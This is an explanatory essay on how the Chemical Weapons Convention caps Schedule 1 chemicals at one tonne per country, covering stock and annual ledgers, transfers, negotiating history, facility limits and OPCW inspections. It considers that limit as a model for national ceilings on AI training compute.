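# The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals as a model for national ceilings on AI training compute

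## The Chemical Weapons Convention, its lists of chemicals, and AI training compute

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires member countries to destroy any they have. It entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, oversees the treaty and counts 193 member countries, which the treaty calls States Parties. Four members of the United Nations have not joined. Israel signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

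The Convention's one-tonne rule also bars each State Party from holding more than one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals at any time, or acquiring more than one tonne in a year. This limit is why the treaty comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). The computing used to train an AI model is also a quantity, and a treaty could in principle set a national limit on it.

### The ban and the body that oversees it

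Under Article I, each State Party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or keep chemical weapons, pass them to anyone, or use them (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *General Obligations*). It also agrees not to make military preparations to use them, or to help or encourage anyone else to do what the treaty forbids. Each State Party must destroy its chemical weapons, any that it abandoned on another State Party's territory, and its plants for producing them.

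*Fundamental Provisions*, by India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), divides the Convention's obligations into negative ones (to avoid chemical weapons) and positive ones, which include encouraging peaceful chemistry. Most of the treaty's complications arise because its drafters were writing rules for a large civilian industry as well as for armies.

The OPCW has three main parts. All the States Parties meet once a year as the Conference, a smaller Executive Council handles business between meetings, and a Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. Governments send the Secretariat declarations of what their plants and laboratories have made and plan to make, and inspectors visit many of those sites to check the declarations.

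### The general purpose criterion

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but the German army also released it at Ypres in 1915, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. A chemical weapons treaty therefore has to cover chlorine without banning the chemical itself.

The way out is a rule that lawyers and diplomats call the general purpose criterion. As The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains with chlorine as the example, the Convention prohibits purposes rather than substances, and prohibition is the default. The rule sits inside the definition of a chemical weapon in Article II, which the OPCW publishes. The definition begins with all toxic chemicals and their precursors, meaning the ingredients that react to form them. "Toxic" covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes.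 Out of that enormous class the definition then releases whatever meets two conditions:

- somebody intends the chemical for a purpose that the Convention does not prohibit;
- the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

Article II also lists the permitted purposes. They are industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful uses; protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; law enforcement; and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as burning it as rocket fuel.

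The second condition, which OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the principle of consistency, gives inspectors something to measure, whereas the first relies on a stated intention. Any government can call a store of nerve agent a research stock, but it will struggle to name research that needs several hundred tonnes. Even a single gram of sarin, far below the one-tonne limit, is a chemical weapon if someone made it to kill.

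The criterion sets no numerical limit. The amount allowed depends on the chemical and the reason for having it, so a quantity of chlorine that would be normal at a waterworks could be suspicious at an artillery depot. This vagueness allows the ban to cover chemicals invented after the convention was drafted, but it also means that governments can disagree, in good faith or bad, about whether a particular store is allowed.

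### The three schedules

A definition this wide touches most of the chemical industry, and no inspectorate could watch all of it equally. The Convention therefore has three lists of chemicals that need closer attention, called schedules. These guide declarations and inspections, but under the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The difference mattered in 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent of the Novichok family against a former Russian intelligence officer and his daughter. The agent was not on any schedule, but it was still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion. In 2019 the States Parties agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1.

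Schedule 1 is the strictest list. The annex gives three criteria to weigh when deciding whether a chemical belongs there, and a chemical need not meet all of them. The first is whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. The second is whether it otherwise poses a high risk, because its structure closely resembles that of a listed chemical, because it combines lethal or incapacitating toxicity with other properties that suit a weapon, or because it can be used as an ingredient in the final stage of producing a listed agent. The third is whether it has "little or no use for purposes not prohibited under this Convention".

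Schedule 1 includes the nerve agents sarin, soman, tabun and VX, the mustard agents that blister skin and lungs, and some close relatives and precursors. It also includes two natural poisons, ricin from castor beans and saxitoxin from cyanobacteria.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a "significant" risk, compared with a "high" risk for Schedule 1, and many of them are precursors. One of its guidelines is that nobody produces the chemical in large commercial quantities for lawful purposes, though industry uses some Schedule 2 chemicals on a modest scale, for instance in inks and flame retardants. The corresponding guideline for Schedule 3 is that lawful producers *may* make the chemical in large commercial quantities.

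So the lists reflect ordinary usefulness as well as danger, and some dangerous chemicals are also useful. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because plastics makers use very large amounts of it. Chlorine is not on any schedule.

The legal consequences differ just as much. Schedule 1 is the only list with a national limit on quantity. A State Party may produce any amount of phosgene, for example, if it declares the larger plants and admits inspectors.

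Only 24 States Parties had declared planned activities at Schedule 1 facilities for 2026, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). They include the United States, China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Switzerland. The same note lists 37 States Parties that had planned activities to declare at plants that handle Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals.

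### Why the treaty leaves room for some nerve agent

Although Schedule 1 chemicals have "little or no use", Part VI of the Convention's Verification Annex allows States Parties to make or hold them for four purposes only: research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*). These permitted purposes are narrower than the general list in Article II, which also includes industry, agriculture, law enforcement and other military uses.

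An army may lawfully make small amounts of the chemical agents the treaty is meant to abolish, provided they are for protective purposes. The threat remains despite the ban because a few countries have never joined, a member might cheat, and private groups ignore treaties. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, for example, released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Soldiers and rescue workers therefore need protective equipment that has been tested.

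A gas mask's filter blocks a given agent for only a certain time, and the people who will wear the mask want to know how long. Laboratories do much of their testing with safer substitutes, but a substitute copies only some of the real chemical's properties, so testers eventually have to use the agent itself. Detectors raise a similar problem, because they must respond to a trace of nerve agent but not to diesel fumes.

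Antidotes are harder still. Nerve agents block acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that clears away a chemical signal between nerve cells. The signal then builds up, and high doses cause seizures, paralysis and loss of consciousness. Some antidotes free the enzyme, but a drug that does this well after exposure to one agent may do little after exposure to another, so researchers have to test each drug against each agent.

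Some Schedule 1 chemicals have small medical uses. One of the nitrogen mustards became the first modern chemotherapy drug in the 1940s, and doctors still prescribe it as a gel for a rare lymphoma of the skin. Saxitoxin causes paralytic shellfish poisoning, and laboratories that test for it need samples for comparison. Transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals between States Parties normally require 30 days' notice to the OPCW. The States Parties found this too slow for saxitoxin, so transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes require notice only by the time of the transfer.

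The drafters chose to allow defensive work with Schedule 1 chemicals but keep it small. The work carries a risk, because a laboratory that makes nerve agent to test masks has staff who know how to make it, and a government could hide a weapons programme behind a defensive one. A complete ban would remove that cover, but it would also leave law-abiding countries unsure whether their masks and antidotes worked, and it would not stop a country that meant to cheat. Each State Party must therefore limit its Schedule 1 chemicals to the types and amounts that the permitted purposes can justify, and the one-tonne rule adds a flat limit.

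### Training an AI model, and counting the work

For AI, a national limit could apply to the computing used for training. The AI model behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters, which start as random values. A computer runs text through the model, which predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) at each point. The computer compares the prediction with the actual next token, calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. For a large model, it repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

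The model produced by this first large run is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then train it further, a stage called post-training. They may show it examples of good answers, or have it attempt tasks and adjust its parameters to favour the attempts that succeeded. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, and it does not change the parameters.

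Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to create or modify a model's parameters, so it includes post-training. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Chip makers also quote FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, which measures speed rather than amount.

A rule of thumb gives the size of the first large run for the most common design of language model:

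training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out the corrections. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At full speed, a chip that does 10^15 operations a second would need ten years for that, and a thousand such chips would need less than four days. Developers have since trained models with hundreds of times as much compute.

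Inference omits the corrections and takes only about two operations per parameter per token. A 1,000-token answer from GPT-3 therefore takes around 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP, or about a third of a second on the same chip. About 900 million such answers would use as much computing as GPT-3's training run, and the same chips can do both training and inference.

More training compute has generally produced more capable models, which worries people who want limits. They fear that models could help attackers build weapons or break into essential computer systems, or could escape human control. They want the limits to be international because a country that holds back alone may only give a rival the lead, and because a dangerous model could cause damage outside the country that trained it. They favor limiting compute because large amounts of it require chips, buildings and electricity, which inspectors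 can measure more easily than ideas. Opponents argue that such limits would slow useful science and medicine and entrench whoever is already ahead, and many doubt that rival governments would agree to a limit or let anyone check it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a fixed limit on how much of the most dangerous chemicals each country may make. Could a treaty also limit how much compute each country may use to train the most capable AI models?

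## How much of a Schedule 1 chemical a country may hold and acquire

Anyone drafting a national limit on computing would have to decide what to count, over what period, and how to treat transfers across borders. The Chemical Weapons Convention settles these questions for Schedule 1 chemicals in about a page of text, and the States Parties have since worked out many of the details.

The core of it is paragraph 2 of Part VI of the Verification Annex, which starts from a prohibition. Under the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a State Party may not make, obtain, keep, hand over or use any Schedule 1 chemical unless it meets four conditions:

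- it applies the chemicals to research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes;
- the types and quantities are "strictly limited to those which can be justified for such purposes";
- the total it has for those purposes at any given time is one tonne or less;
- the total it acquires for them in any year, through production, withdrawal from chemical weapons stocks and transfer, is one tonne or less.

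A tonne is 1,000 kilograms. The drafters joined the four conditions with "and", so a country that fails any one of them has broken the rule.

### Four conditions at once

The first condition leaves out industry, so a manufacturer that discovered a commercial use for sarin could not make sarin on that basis.

In practice, the second condition limits most countries. Suppose a defence laboratory needs two kilograms of nerve agent a year to test masks and detectors. Its government may hold roughly that much, plus any margin it can justify, but not 300 kilograms just because that is under a tonne. The condition also covers "types", so a good reason for holding mustard agent does not justify holding VX. As with the general purpose criterion, there is no formula, so governments can argue over the right figure.

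The two weight limits apply whatever a country's reasons, so a country that needs 1.2 tonnes still may not have them. A country is not automatically entitled to amounts under a tonne either, and even five kilograms break the rule if it cannot justify them.

The Convention probably sets a numerical limit, even if the test of justification is usually stricter, because inspectors can check a weight without judging how many masks an army should test. At a country's main production site, paragraph 21 directs them to verify that the quantities are correctly declared and "in particular" that the total does not exceed one tonne.

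### Two ledgers

The third condition limits a country's stock, which is the amount it holds at any moment, and the fourth limits how much it acquires in a year. The stock is what the country held at the start of the year, plus everything it has acquired since, minus everything it has used up, destroyed or sent abroad. Only the acquisitions count towards the yearly limit.

Two imaginary countries show how the limits come apart. All amounts are in tonnes.

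| Step | Held afterwards | Acquired so far this year |
|---|---|---|
| Country A starts the year | 0.7 | 0 |
| Country A makes 0.4 | 1.1 (over the limit) | 0.4 |
| Country B starts the year | 0 | 0 |
| Country B makes 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Country B uses up all 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Country B makes 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 (over the limit) |

Country A acquired well under a tonne that year but holds more than a tonne. It could have avoided the breach by using up 0.1 tonnes before it made the new batch. Country B never holds more than 0.6 tonnes, yet it breaks the yearly limit, because using up a chemical lowers the stock but not the total acquired that year.

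The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, a guide for governments, repeats the treaty's definition of consuming, or "using up", a chemical as converting it into another chemical through a reaction. Read literally, this means that sarin trapped in a test filter is still in the country's possession until someone breaks it down.

Either limit alone would leave a large gap. With only the yearly limit, a country that made a tonne a year and used none of it would have ten tonnes after a decade. With only the stock limit, a country could make ten tonnes in a single year, provided it recorded using up each batch before starting the next. Such records are hard to check afterwards, because inspectors can weigh only the agent still in storage. Under the yearly limit, a government that faked every record of consumption could divert at most one tonne a year of its declared production and imports, plus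 whatever it held at the start.

The annual limit has a gap at New Year, though. Paragraph 2 does not define "year", and countries make their declarations by calendar year. If the limit also applies by calendar year, a country could make a tonne in December, use it up, and make another in January. It would have acquired two tonnes in two months without exceeding the limit on holdings or the annual limit, and the only obstacle would be the need to justify the quantity. A rolling limit, covering any twelve-month period, would not have this problem.

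The treaty counts withdrawal from chemical weapons stocks as acquisition because some countries joined with arsenals. Without limits on withdrawal, a government could have moved mustard agent from a weapons depot to a defence laboratory and called it research material. Paragraph 2 allows such a withdrawal only under the four conditions, and the amount withdrawn counts toward the year's one-tonne limit just as new production does. The rule matters less today because the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, but it would still apply to any country that joined with chemical weapons.

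### What goes on the scales

Both limits apply to the combined weight of all Schedule 1 chemicals, whatever their toxicity. A kilogram of VX counts the same as a kilogram of mustard agent, although a drop of VX on the skin can kill and a drop of mustard agent typically raises a blister.

Negotiators considered treating the deadliest substances separately. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide to the talks written for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an American proposal to ban production of more than 10 grams a year of "ultra-toxic chemicals", a subcategory that probably meant toxins such as ricin and saxitoxin. The proposal came up in discussions of production outside a country's main facility, and the final Part VI has no such subcategory. A single total is easier to check than one weighted by toxicity, but it is a poor measure of how much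 harm a given stock could do.

Schedule 1 also includes some precursors, which count by weight just as finished agents do. The treaty defines production as forming a chemical through a reaction. If a laboratory makes 0.6 tonnes of a listed precursor and converts it into 0.6 tonnes of a listed agent in the same year, then on the treaty's plain wording it has produced 1.2 tonnes, even though it never held more than about 0.6 tonnes at once.

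For solutions and other mixtures, only the listed chemical counts. The OPCW handbook instructs governments to leave out the weight of the container and, where a product is less than pure, to declare the quantity of the chemical in it. A government would therefore declare 200 kilograms of a 5 per cent solution as 10 kilograms.

Natural poisons needed their own rules because most of them are never synthesised. The States Parties decided in 1997 that extracting a Schedule 1 chemical from a natural source counts as acquiring it, so a laboratory that purifies saxitoxin from shellfish has to count the saxitoxin as acquired. Castor oil mills do not have to report ricin, even though the beans they crush contain it, because the process destroys the ricin and the mill never isolates it.

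Many chemicals can be turned into salts, which are often easier to store. Only two entries in Schedule 1 mention salts, and the OPCW does not currently regard salts of the other listed chemicals as Schedule 1 chemicals. A toxic compound can therefore count towards the one-tonne limit in one form but not in another. Under the general purpose criterion, a salt made for a weapon is still a chemical weapon, even if it does not count towards the limit.

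Industrial reactions can produce small, unwanted amounts of a Schedule 1 chemical. The United States deals with these traces through its "round to zero" rule, described in *Schedule 1 Information and Forms* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A company may treat the amount as zero if Schedule 1 chemicals are present only as unavoidable by-products or impurities and together make up 0.5 per cent or less of the material.

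The threshold is a concentration, so larger batches can contain more of the listed chemical without it being counted. Ten tonnes of product with a 0.4 per cent impurity contain 40 kilograms of the chemical. That is 4 per cent of a country's one-tonne limit, yet it is rounded down to zero. The word "unavoidable" guards against abuse, because a company that deliberately made the impurity, or separated and kept it, could hardly rely on the rule.

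The treaty's drafters made a similar allowance when they defined a chemical weapons production facility, which a country must destroy. In the passage of Article II that NACWC reproduces, the definition excludes a plant if the chemical is an unavoidable by-product of lawful activity and makes up no more than 3 per cent of total output, and if the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. It also excludes a plant whose capacity to make the chemical is less than one tonne.

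### Moving chemicals between countries

A State Party may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another State Party, and only for the four permitted purposes. The recipient may not pass them on to a third country. A State Party also may not avoid the limits by keeping a stock in a country outside the treaty, because paragraph 1 forbids it to produce, acquire, retain or use Schedule 1 chemicals outside the territory of States Parties.

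Because a country may not pass on the Schedule 1 chemicals it receives, it cannot act as a wholesaler, and transfers are easier to track. Both countries must give the OPCW the usual 30 days' notice of a transfer. Each must also declare the year's transfers within 90 days of the end of the year, giving the quantity, recipient and purpose of each one, so the OPCW can compare two accounts of the same shipment. According to the OPCW handbook, the reporting duty applies to any quantity at any concentration. This is hard to reconcile with the American practice of rounding small impurities in imports and exports to zero.

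When one country makes a Schedule 1 chemical and sends it to another, the amount shipped counts towards both countries' yearly acquisition limits. Once shipped, it counts towards only the recipient's stock limit. Suppose Country C makes 0.8 tonnes and sends 0.5 of them to Country D. Country C now holds 0.3 tonnes, but it has still acquired 0.8 and may make only 0.2 more that year. Country D has acquired 0.5 tonnes without making any.

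The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* summarises the Schedule 1 rule as a one-tonne cap on the amount "given or acquired at any given time". This merges the limit on what a country holds with the limit on what it acquires, and also counts exports towards the total. Under the treaty's wording, an export only reduces what the sender holds.

Delayed and cancelled transfers also cause practical problems. The OPCW reports that, in a number of cases, governments have notified a transfer and then cancelled it or postponed it until the following year without telling the Secretariat. A postponement moves the quantity from the recipient's total for one year to its total for the next.

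The original treaty had no exception to the 30 days' notice required for transfers, which proved too slow for laboratories that test for shellfish poisoning. In 1999 the States Parties added paragraph 5bis, an exception for transfers of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin. It changes only the timing of the notice, so countries still notify these transfers, declare them at the end of the year, and count them. Such transfers barely affect the one-tonne limit, since it would take 200 million transfers of 5 milligrams to reach it. A procedural rule written with larger shipments in mind had obstructed the testing, and the States Parties fixed the problem without changing the limit.

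### Where the tonne came from

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ceiling in private talks on chemical weapons in Geneva in the late 1970s, years before the one-tonne figure first appears in the documents now public. According to *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1978), the American delegation presented its views in April 1978 on the quantities of toxic chemicals to allow for protective purposes, and the Soviet side agreed in principle to a ceiling on the "super-toxic" ones. The telegram gives no figure. Another telegram from the US mission in Geneva (1979) reported "some progress" on defining limits for super-toxic chemicals not related to chemical warfare.

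The USSR's *Basic provisions of a convention* (July 1982) already contained much of the final convention's design. It proposed limiting the super-toxic lethal chemicals that a country acquired each year, or had available at any time, to a "minimal" quantity, never more than one metric ton. Countries that made such chemicals were to do so at a single specialised facility.

The United States (1983) replied the following February with its own detailed views, which proposed the same one-ton limit. The US limit applied only to chemicals for protective purposes, whereas the Soviet limit covered every permitted purpose, including industry and medicine. Unlike the Soviet limit, it counted key precursors as well as finished agents. The United States also proposed capping transfers for protective purposes at 100 grams in any 12-month period, but Part VI does not include that cap.

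Neither government explained why it chose one ton over half a ton or five. *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, a 1984 Soviet booklet reprinted by the Marxists Internet Archive, states that the 1982 proposal took into account the results of the Soviet-American talks. The two sides may therefore have settled on the number in private before either published it. That would explain why their figures matched so quickly, but the public record is too thin to confirm this guess.

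The figure then seems to have attracted little dispute. At the end of 1989, the shared draft of the treaty limited each country to one metric ton at any given time. Bernauer discusses the questions negotiators still had to settle about the main production facility, such as whether its reaction vessels should hold 1, 10 or 100 litres, but does not list the one-ton limit among them.

The proposals of 1982 and 1983 defined the limited chemicals by toxicity, whereas the treaty lists them. The American paper set the threshold at a median lethal dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, injected under the skin, so a new agent would have counted as soon as someone tested it and found it toxic enough. Under the treaty, a new agent counts only if its chemical family is already on the list or the States Parties add it.

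The lack of a stated reason matters to anyone who wants to copy the rule. Negotiators may have based the one-tonne limit on how much was needed to test masks and antidotes, or on how much an army would need to fight with, or they may simply have picked a round number. Several delegations, mostly Western, argued that the reporting thresholds for other chemicals should match "militarily significant quantities", but none of these documents applies that idea to the one-tonne limit.

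### One tonne against an arsenal

One tonne is tiny by military standards. The eight States Parties that declared chemical weapons after joining had about 72,000 tonnes of agent between them, most of it Schedule 1 chemicals. Russia had some 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. Even Albania, which declared one of the smallest stockpiles, had about 16 tonnes.

According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in June 1990 to cut their stockpiles to 5,000 metric tons each. The agreement never took effect, but it would have left each country with 5,000 times what the Convention now allows for all four permitted purposes combined. Even if all 193 States Parties could justify holding a full tonne, their combined holdings would be less than 0.3 per cent of the stockpiles that the eight countries declared.

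So a country that keeps to the limit cannot build a stockpile like those of the Cold War, but it could still do terrible damage. At the American paper's threshold for a super-toxic chemical, the median lethal dose for a 70-kilogram person is 35 milligrams, so a tonne contains more than 28 million such doses. Most of the agent in any real attack is wasted. But the few kilograms of impure sarin that a sect released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

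A government could make hundreds of times that amount without reaching either weight limit. Inspectors would have to find out what the chemical was for, because they could not determine that from its weight alone.

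## Where Schedule 1 chemicals may be made, and how production is checked

Inspectors can check compliance with a weight limit only if they know which buildings to visit. Part VI of the Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, therefore restricts where a country may make Schedule 1 chemicals as well as how much it may have. A country that makes more than small amounts must do so at one plant, called the single small-scale facility. Under three exceptions, a country may make smaller amounts elsewhere.

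| Kind of site | Purposes | Most it may make in a year | Number allowed per country | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four permitted purposes | 1 tonne, under the one-tonne rule | One | Yes |
| Other facility for protective purposes | Protective only | 10 kg | One | Yes |
| Other facilities for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Those three | 10 kg each (the category starts at 100 g) | No limit | Yes |
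| Small laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No limit | No |

The government must approve every site in the first three rows. Part VI leaves out a laboratory that makes exactly 100 grams, since one paragraph covers "more than 100 g" and the next "less than 100g". The OPCW handbook groups such a laboratory with the larger sites, which need approval.

Protective work has no exemption for small amounts. A university chemist may make 50 grams of a nitrogen mustard for cancer research without anyone telling the OPCW. A defence laboratory that wants one gram of the same chemical to test a glove has to make it at one of the country's two approved sites for protective work, or get it from somewhere else. Part VI gives no reason for the difference. But armed forces do much of the protective work, and a weapons programme could most easily be disguised as protective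 work, so the drafters had good reason to limit it to a few sites.

A country can also import what it needs instead of having a production site. Germany, for example, declared transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2024 but no Schedule 1 facility, according to the OPCW note on annual declarations.

### The equipment limits

No reaction vessel at the single small-scale facility may hold more than 100 litres, the largest of the three sizes that negotiators were considering around 1990. All the vessels larger than 5 litres may together hold no more than 500 litres, so the plant could have at most five 100-litre vessels.

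The production lines also must not be set up for continuous operation. In batch production, workers fill a vessel, let the reaction finish, empty the vessel and start again. In a continuous process, ingredients flow in at one end while the product flows out at the other. Output then depends on the flow rate and running time, and even a small vessel can produce a great deal. The limits on volume would do little to restrict output without this ban.

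Even with both rules, the plant could exceed a tonne quickly. Suppose it has the full 500 litres of vessel capacity, makes 0.2 kilograms of agent per litre in each batch, and completes one batch a day. (The yield and batch rate are invented for illustration.) It would make 100 kilograms a day and reach one tonne in ten working days. At that rate, it would take 160 working days to match Albania's old stockpile of about 16 tonnes and more than a thousand years to match Russia's 40,000 tonnes.

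So the equipment limits stop a country from building a Cold War arsenal at its declared plant, but they do not keep the plant's output within a tonne. They also have a loophole, because vessels of 5 litres or less do not count towards the 500 litres and Part VI does not limit their number. Two hundred 5-litre vessels would add 1,000 litres. The text does not forbid this, though running them all would be laborious and a visiting inspector would almost certainly notice them.

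The treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production facility leaves out plants with a capacity below one tonne, so the same figure also limits what a plant *could* make. The definition covers equipment built or used since 1 January 1946, according to the glossary of the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Capacity means the amount a plant could make in a year, based on test runs or its design. A factory able to make two tonnes of sarin a year would therefore count as a weapons plant even if it had made only five kilograms.

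The definition exempts the single small-scale facility by name. The exemption was probably necessary, because at the hypothetical rate above the facility could make about 25 tonnes in a working year. The treaty therefore limits capacity everywhere except at this facility, where a country may make the most. There it limits the vessels instead and relies on inspectors to check that actual production stays within a tonne.

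The capacity line has greatly affected old weapons plants. Fourteen States Parties declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses.

### From notice to inspection

A government must send the OPCW an initial declaration of a new production site at least 180 days before operations begin. For a single small-scale facility, the declaration includes the precise location and a detailed technical description, with an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams. For the other declared sites, the government supplies the name, the location and a technical description of whichever parts of the facility the OPCW's Technical Secretariat asks about. A country that already had a site when it joined the Convention had 30 days to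 declare it.

The 180 days also apply to planned changes. A plant may not replace its vessels with larger ones and report the change afterwards.

Before the new site starts work, the government and the OPCW must conclude a facility agreement, which sets out detailed inspection procedures for that site and follows a model that the States Parties approve together. The timing helps the OPCW because the two sides must settle any dispute over procedures before production can begin.

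Inspectors then make an initial inspection of a single small-scale facility, comparing the plant with its declaration and checking the reaction vessels against the volume limits. These limits are the easiest part of the system to verify because a steel vessel has a fixed size and stays in place.

Once the site is running, the government makes two declarations about it each year. The first covers plans for the coming year and is due at least 90 days before that year begins. It lists each Schedule 1 chemical the site is expected to make, with the quantity and purpose. For the smaller declared sites, it must also give the expected production periods, which would help the OPCW time a visit.

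The second declaration covers what actually happened, and is due within 90 days of the end of the year. For each Schedule 1 chemical at a single small-scale facility, it includes:

- the quantity produced and the methods used;
- the names and quantities of any scheduled precursors that went into it;
- the quantity consumed at the site, and why;
- the quantity received from or shipped to other facilities in the country;
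- the largest quantity in storage at any time in the year, and the quantity left at the end.

Inspectors can use the production figure to check the yearly limit and the storage figures to check the stock limit. They can use the precursor figures to check the other figures, because a given amount of agent requires a roughly predictable amount of each ingredient. A plant that used three times as much precursor as its declared output needed would have to explain the excess.

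Most governments send in their plans for the coming year on time. For 2026, 21 of the 24 States Parties with declared Schedule 1 facilities met the deadline of 2 October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). Finland was 11 days late, Serbia 26 and Belgium 34, so the OPCW had all the plans before the year began. Declarations of past activity, which cover all three schedules and other chemical plants, arrive late more often. In 2024, 76 of 102 States Parties met the deadline for these.

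Finally, all declared Schedule 1 sites are subject to routine inspections as part of "systematic verification through on-site inspection and monitoring with on-site instruments". Part VI bases the number, length and timing of these inspections on the risk that a site poses to the Convention, given its chemicals, its characteristics and the work done there, rather than setting a fixed frequency. For the smaller sites, the quantity produced also matters.

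Britain's single small-scale facility is at Porton Down, a defence laboratory in the south of England. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, Britain has had a Schedule 1 inspection every second year since 2013, most recently in 2025. An inspector who arrives after two years has to reconstruct hundreds of working days, and the hypothetical plant above needed only ten to make more than a tonne. The system therefore depends heavily on records and instruments between visits.

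### What inspectors try to establish

At the single small-scale facility, inspectors mainly check the declared output against the one-tonne limit. At the smaller declared sites, they verify three things:

- the site makes no Schedule 1 chemical except the declared ones;
- the government has correctly declared the quantities produced, processed or consumed, and these fit the needs of the declared purpose;
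- nobody diverts the chemical or uses it for something else.

The difference makes some sense. A main facility could exceed the one-tonne limit by itself. A site that may make only 10 kilograms a year is unlikely to push a country over that limit, but it could make the wrong chemical or supply the wrong customer.

Still, the listed aims of inspection include checking the need for the chemical at a laboratory that makes 5 kilograms, but not at a main facility that makes 500. The rule that quantities must be justified applies to both, and inspectors at the main facility also see the declared purpose of whatever it has consumed. But their stated task there is mainly to check a quantity, and a government could comply with the one-tonne limit while making far more than its mask testers need.

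### How many sites and how many visits

The OPCW (2025) counted 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 States Parties at the end of 2024, so at least 20 of those countries had just one. Russia, which once declared the largest stockpile of chemical weapons, was not among the 24 States Parties that declared plans for 2026.

Besides the 28 Schedule 1 facilities, the OPCW could inspect 5,044 other sites, most of them plants that make chemicals on none of the schedules.

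| Kind of site, 2024 | Open to inspection | Inspected | Share inspected | Average inspector days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

An inspector day is one inspector's work for one day, so a team of five that stays four days uses twenty. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would inspect each Schedule 1 facility about once every two and a half years. They give these sites more attention than any others, which is possible because there are so few.

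The OPCW still carries out fewer inspections than it did before the pandemic. It inspected declared industrial and Schedule 1 sites 241 times a year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 times in 2020 and 80 in 2021. By 2024 the number had risen to 200. In a statement to the annual Conference, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India noted that the budget provided for only 210 inspections in 2026 and urged the Secretariat to return to 241 in 2027.

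The OPCW recorded no "uncertainties" in its 200 inspections in 2024, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. In 108, inspectors recommended that the government add information to its declarations. Only six of the 200 involved taking and analysing samples. These results combine all four kinds of site, so readers cannot tell from them how many of the problems arose at Schedule 1 facilities.

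Quantities are much harder to find. The OPCW's annual figures for Schedule 1 facilities include the number of sites, visits and inspector days, but not kilograms. For transfers in 2023, the OPCW reported about 9,336 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. For Schedule 1, it reported only that 17 States Parties had declared 29 transfers.

One exception is the amount that countries withdrew from their chemical weapons stocks for permitted purposes. Between 1997 and July 2023 this came to 2.913 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals, or about 110 kilograms a year for all the countries with stockpiles combined. This suggests that defensive work uses far less than a tonne per country, but the figure excludes chemicals newly made in laboratories. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures how close any country comes to the limit.

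### The total that inspectors never fully add up

The OPCW has more information than it publishes, but not enough for a complete national total. Inspectors at the main facility compare only that plant's production with the limit. A country that made 0.9 tonnes there and imported 0.2 tonnes would pass this check, even though it had broken the yearly limit by acquiring 1.1 tonnes. The Secretariat could catch the breach by adding declared transfers to the production figures, and could also add figures from the smaller declared sites.

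A national total based on declarations to the OPCW could not include small laboratories. A country may have any number of them, each may make just under 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year, and none has to declare anything.

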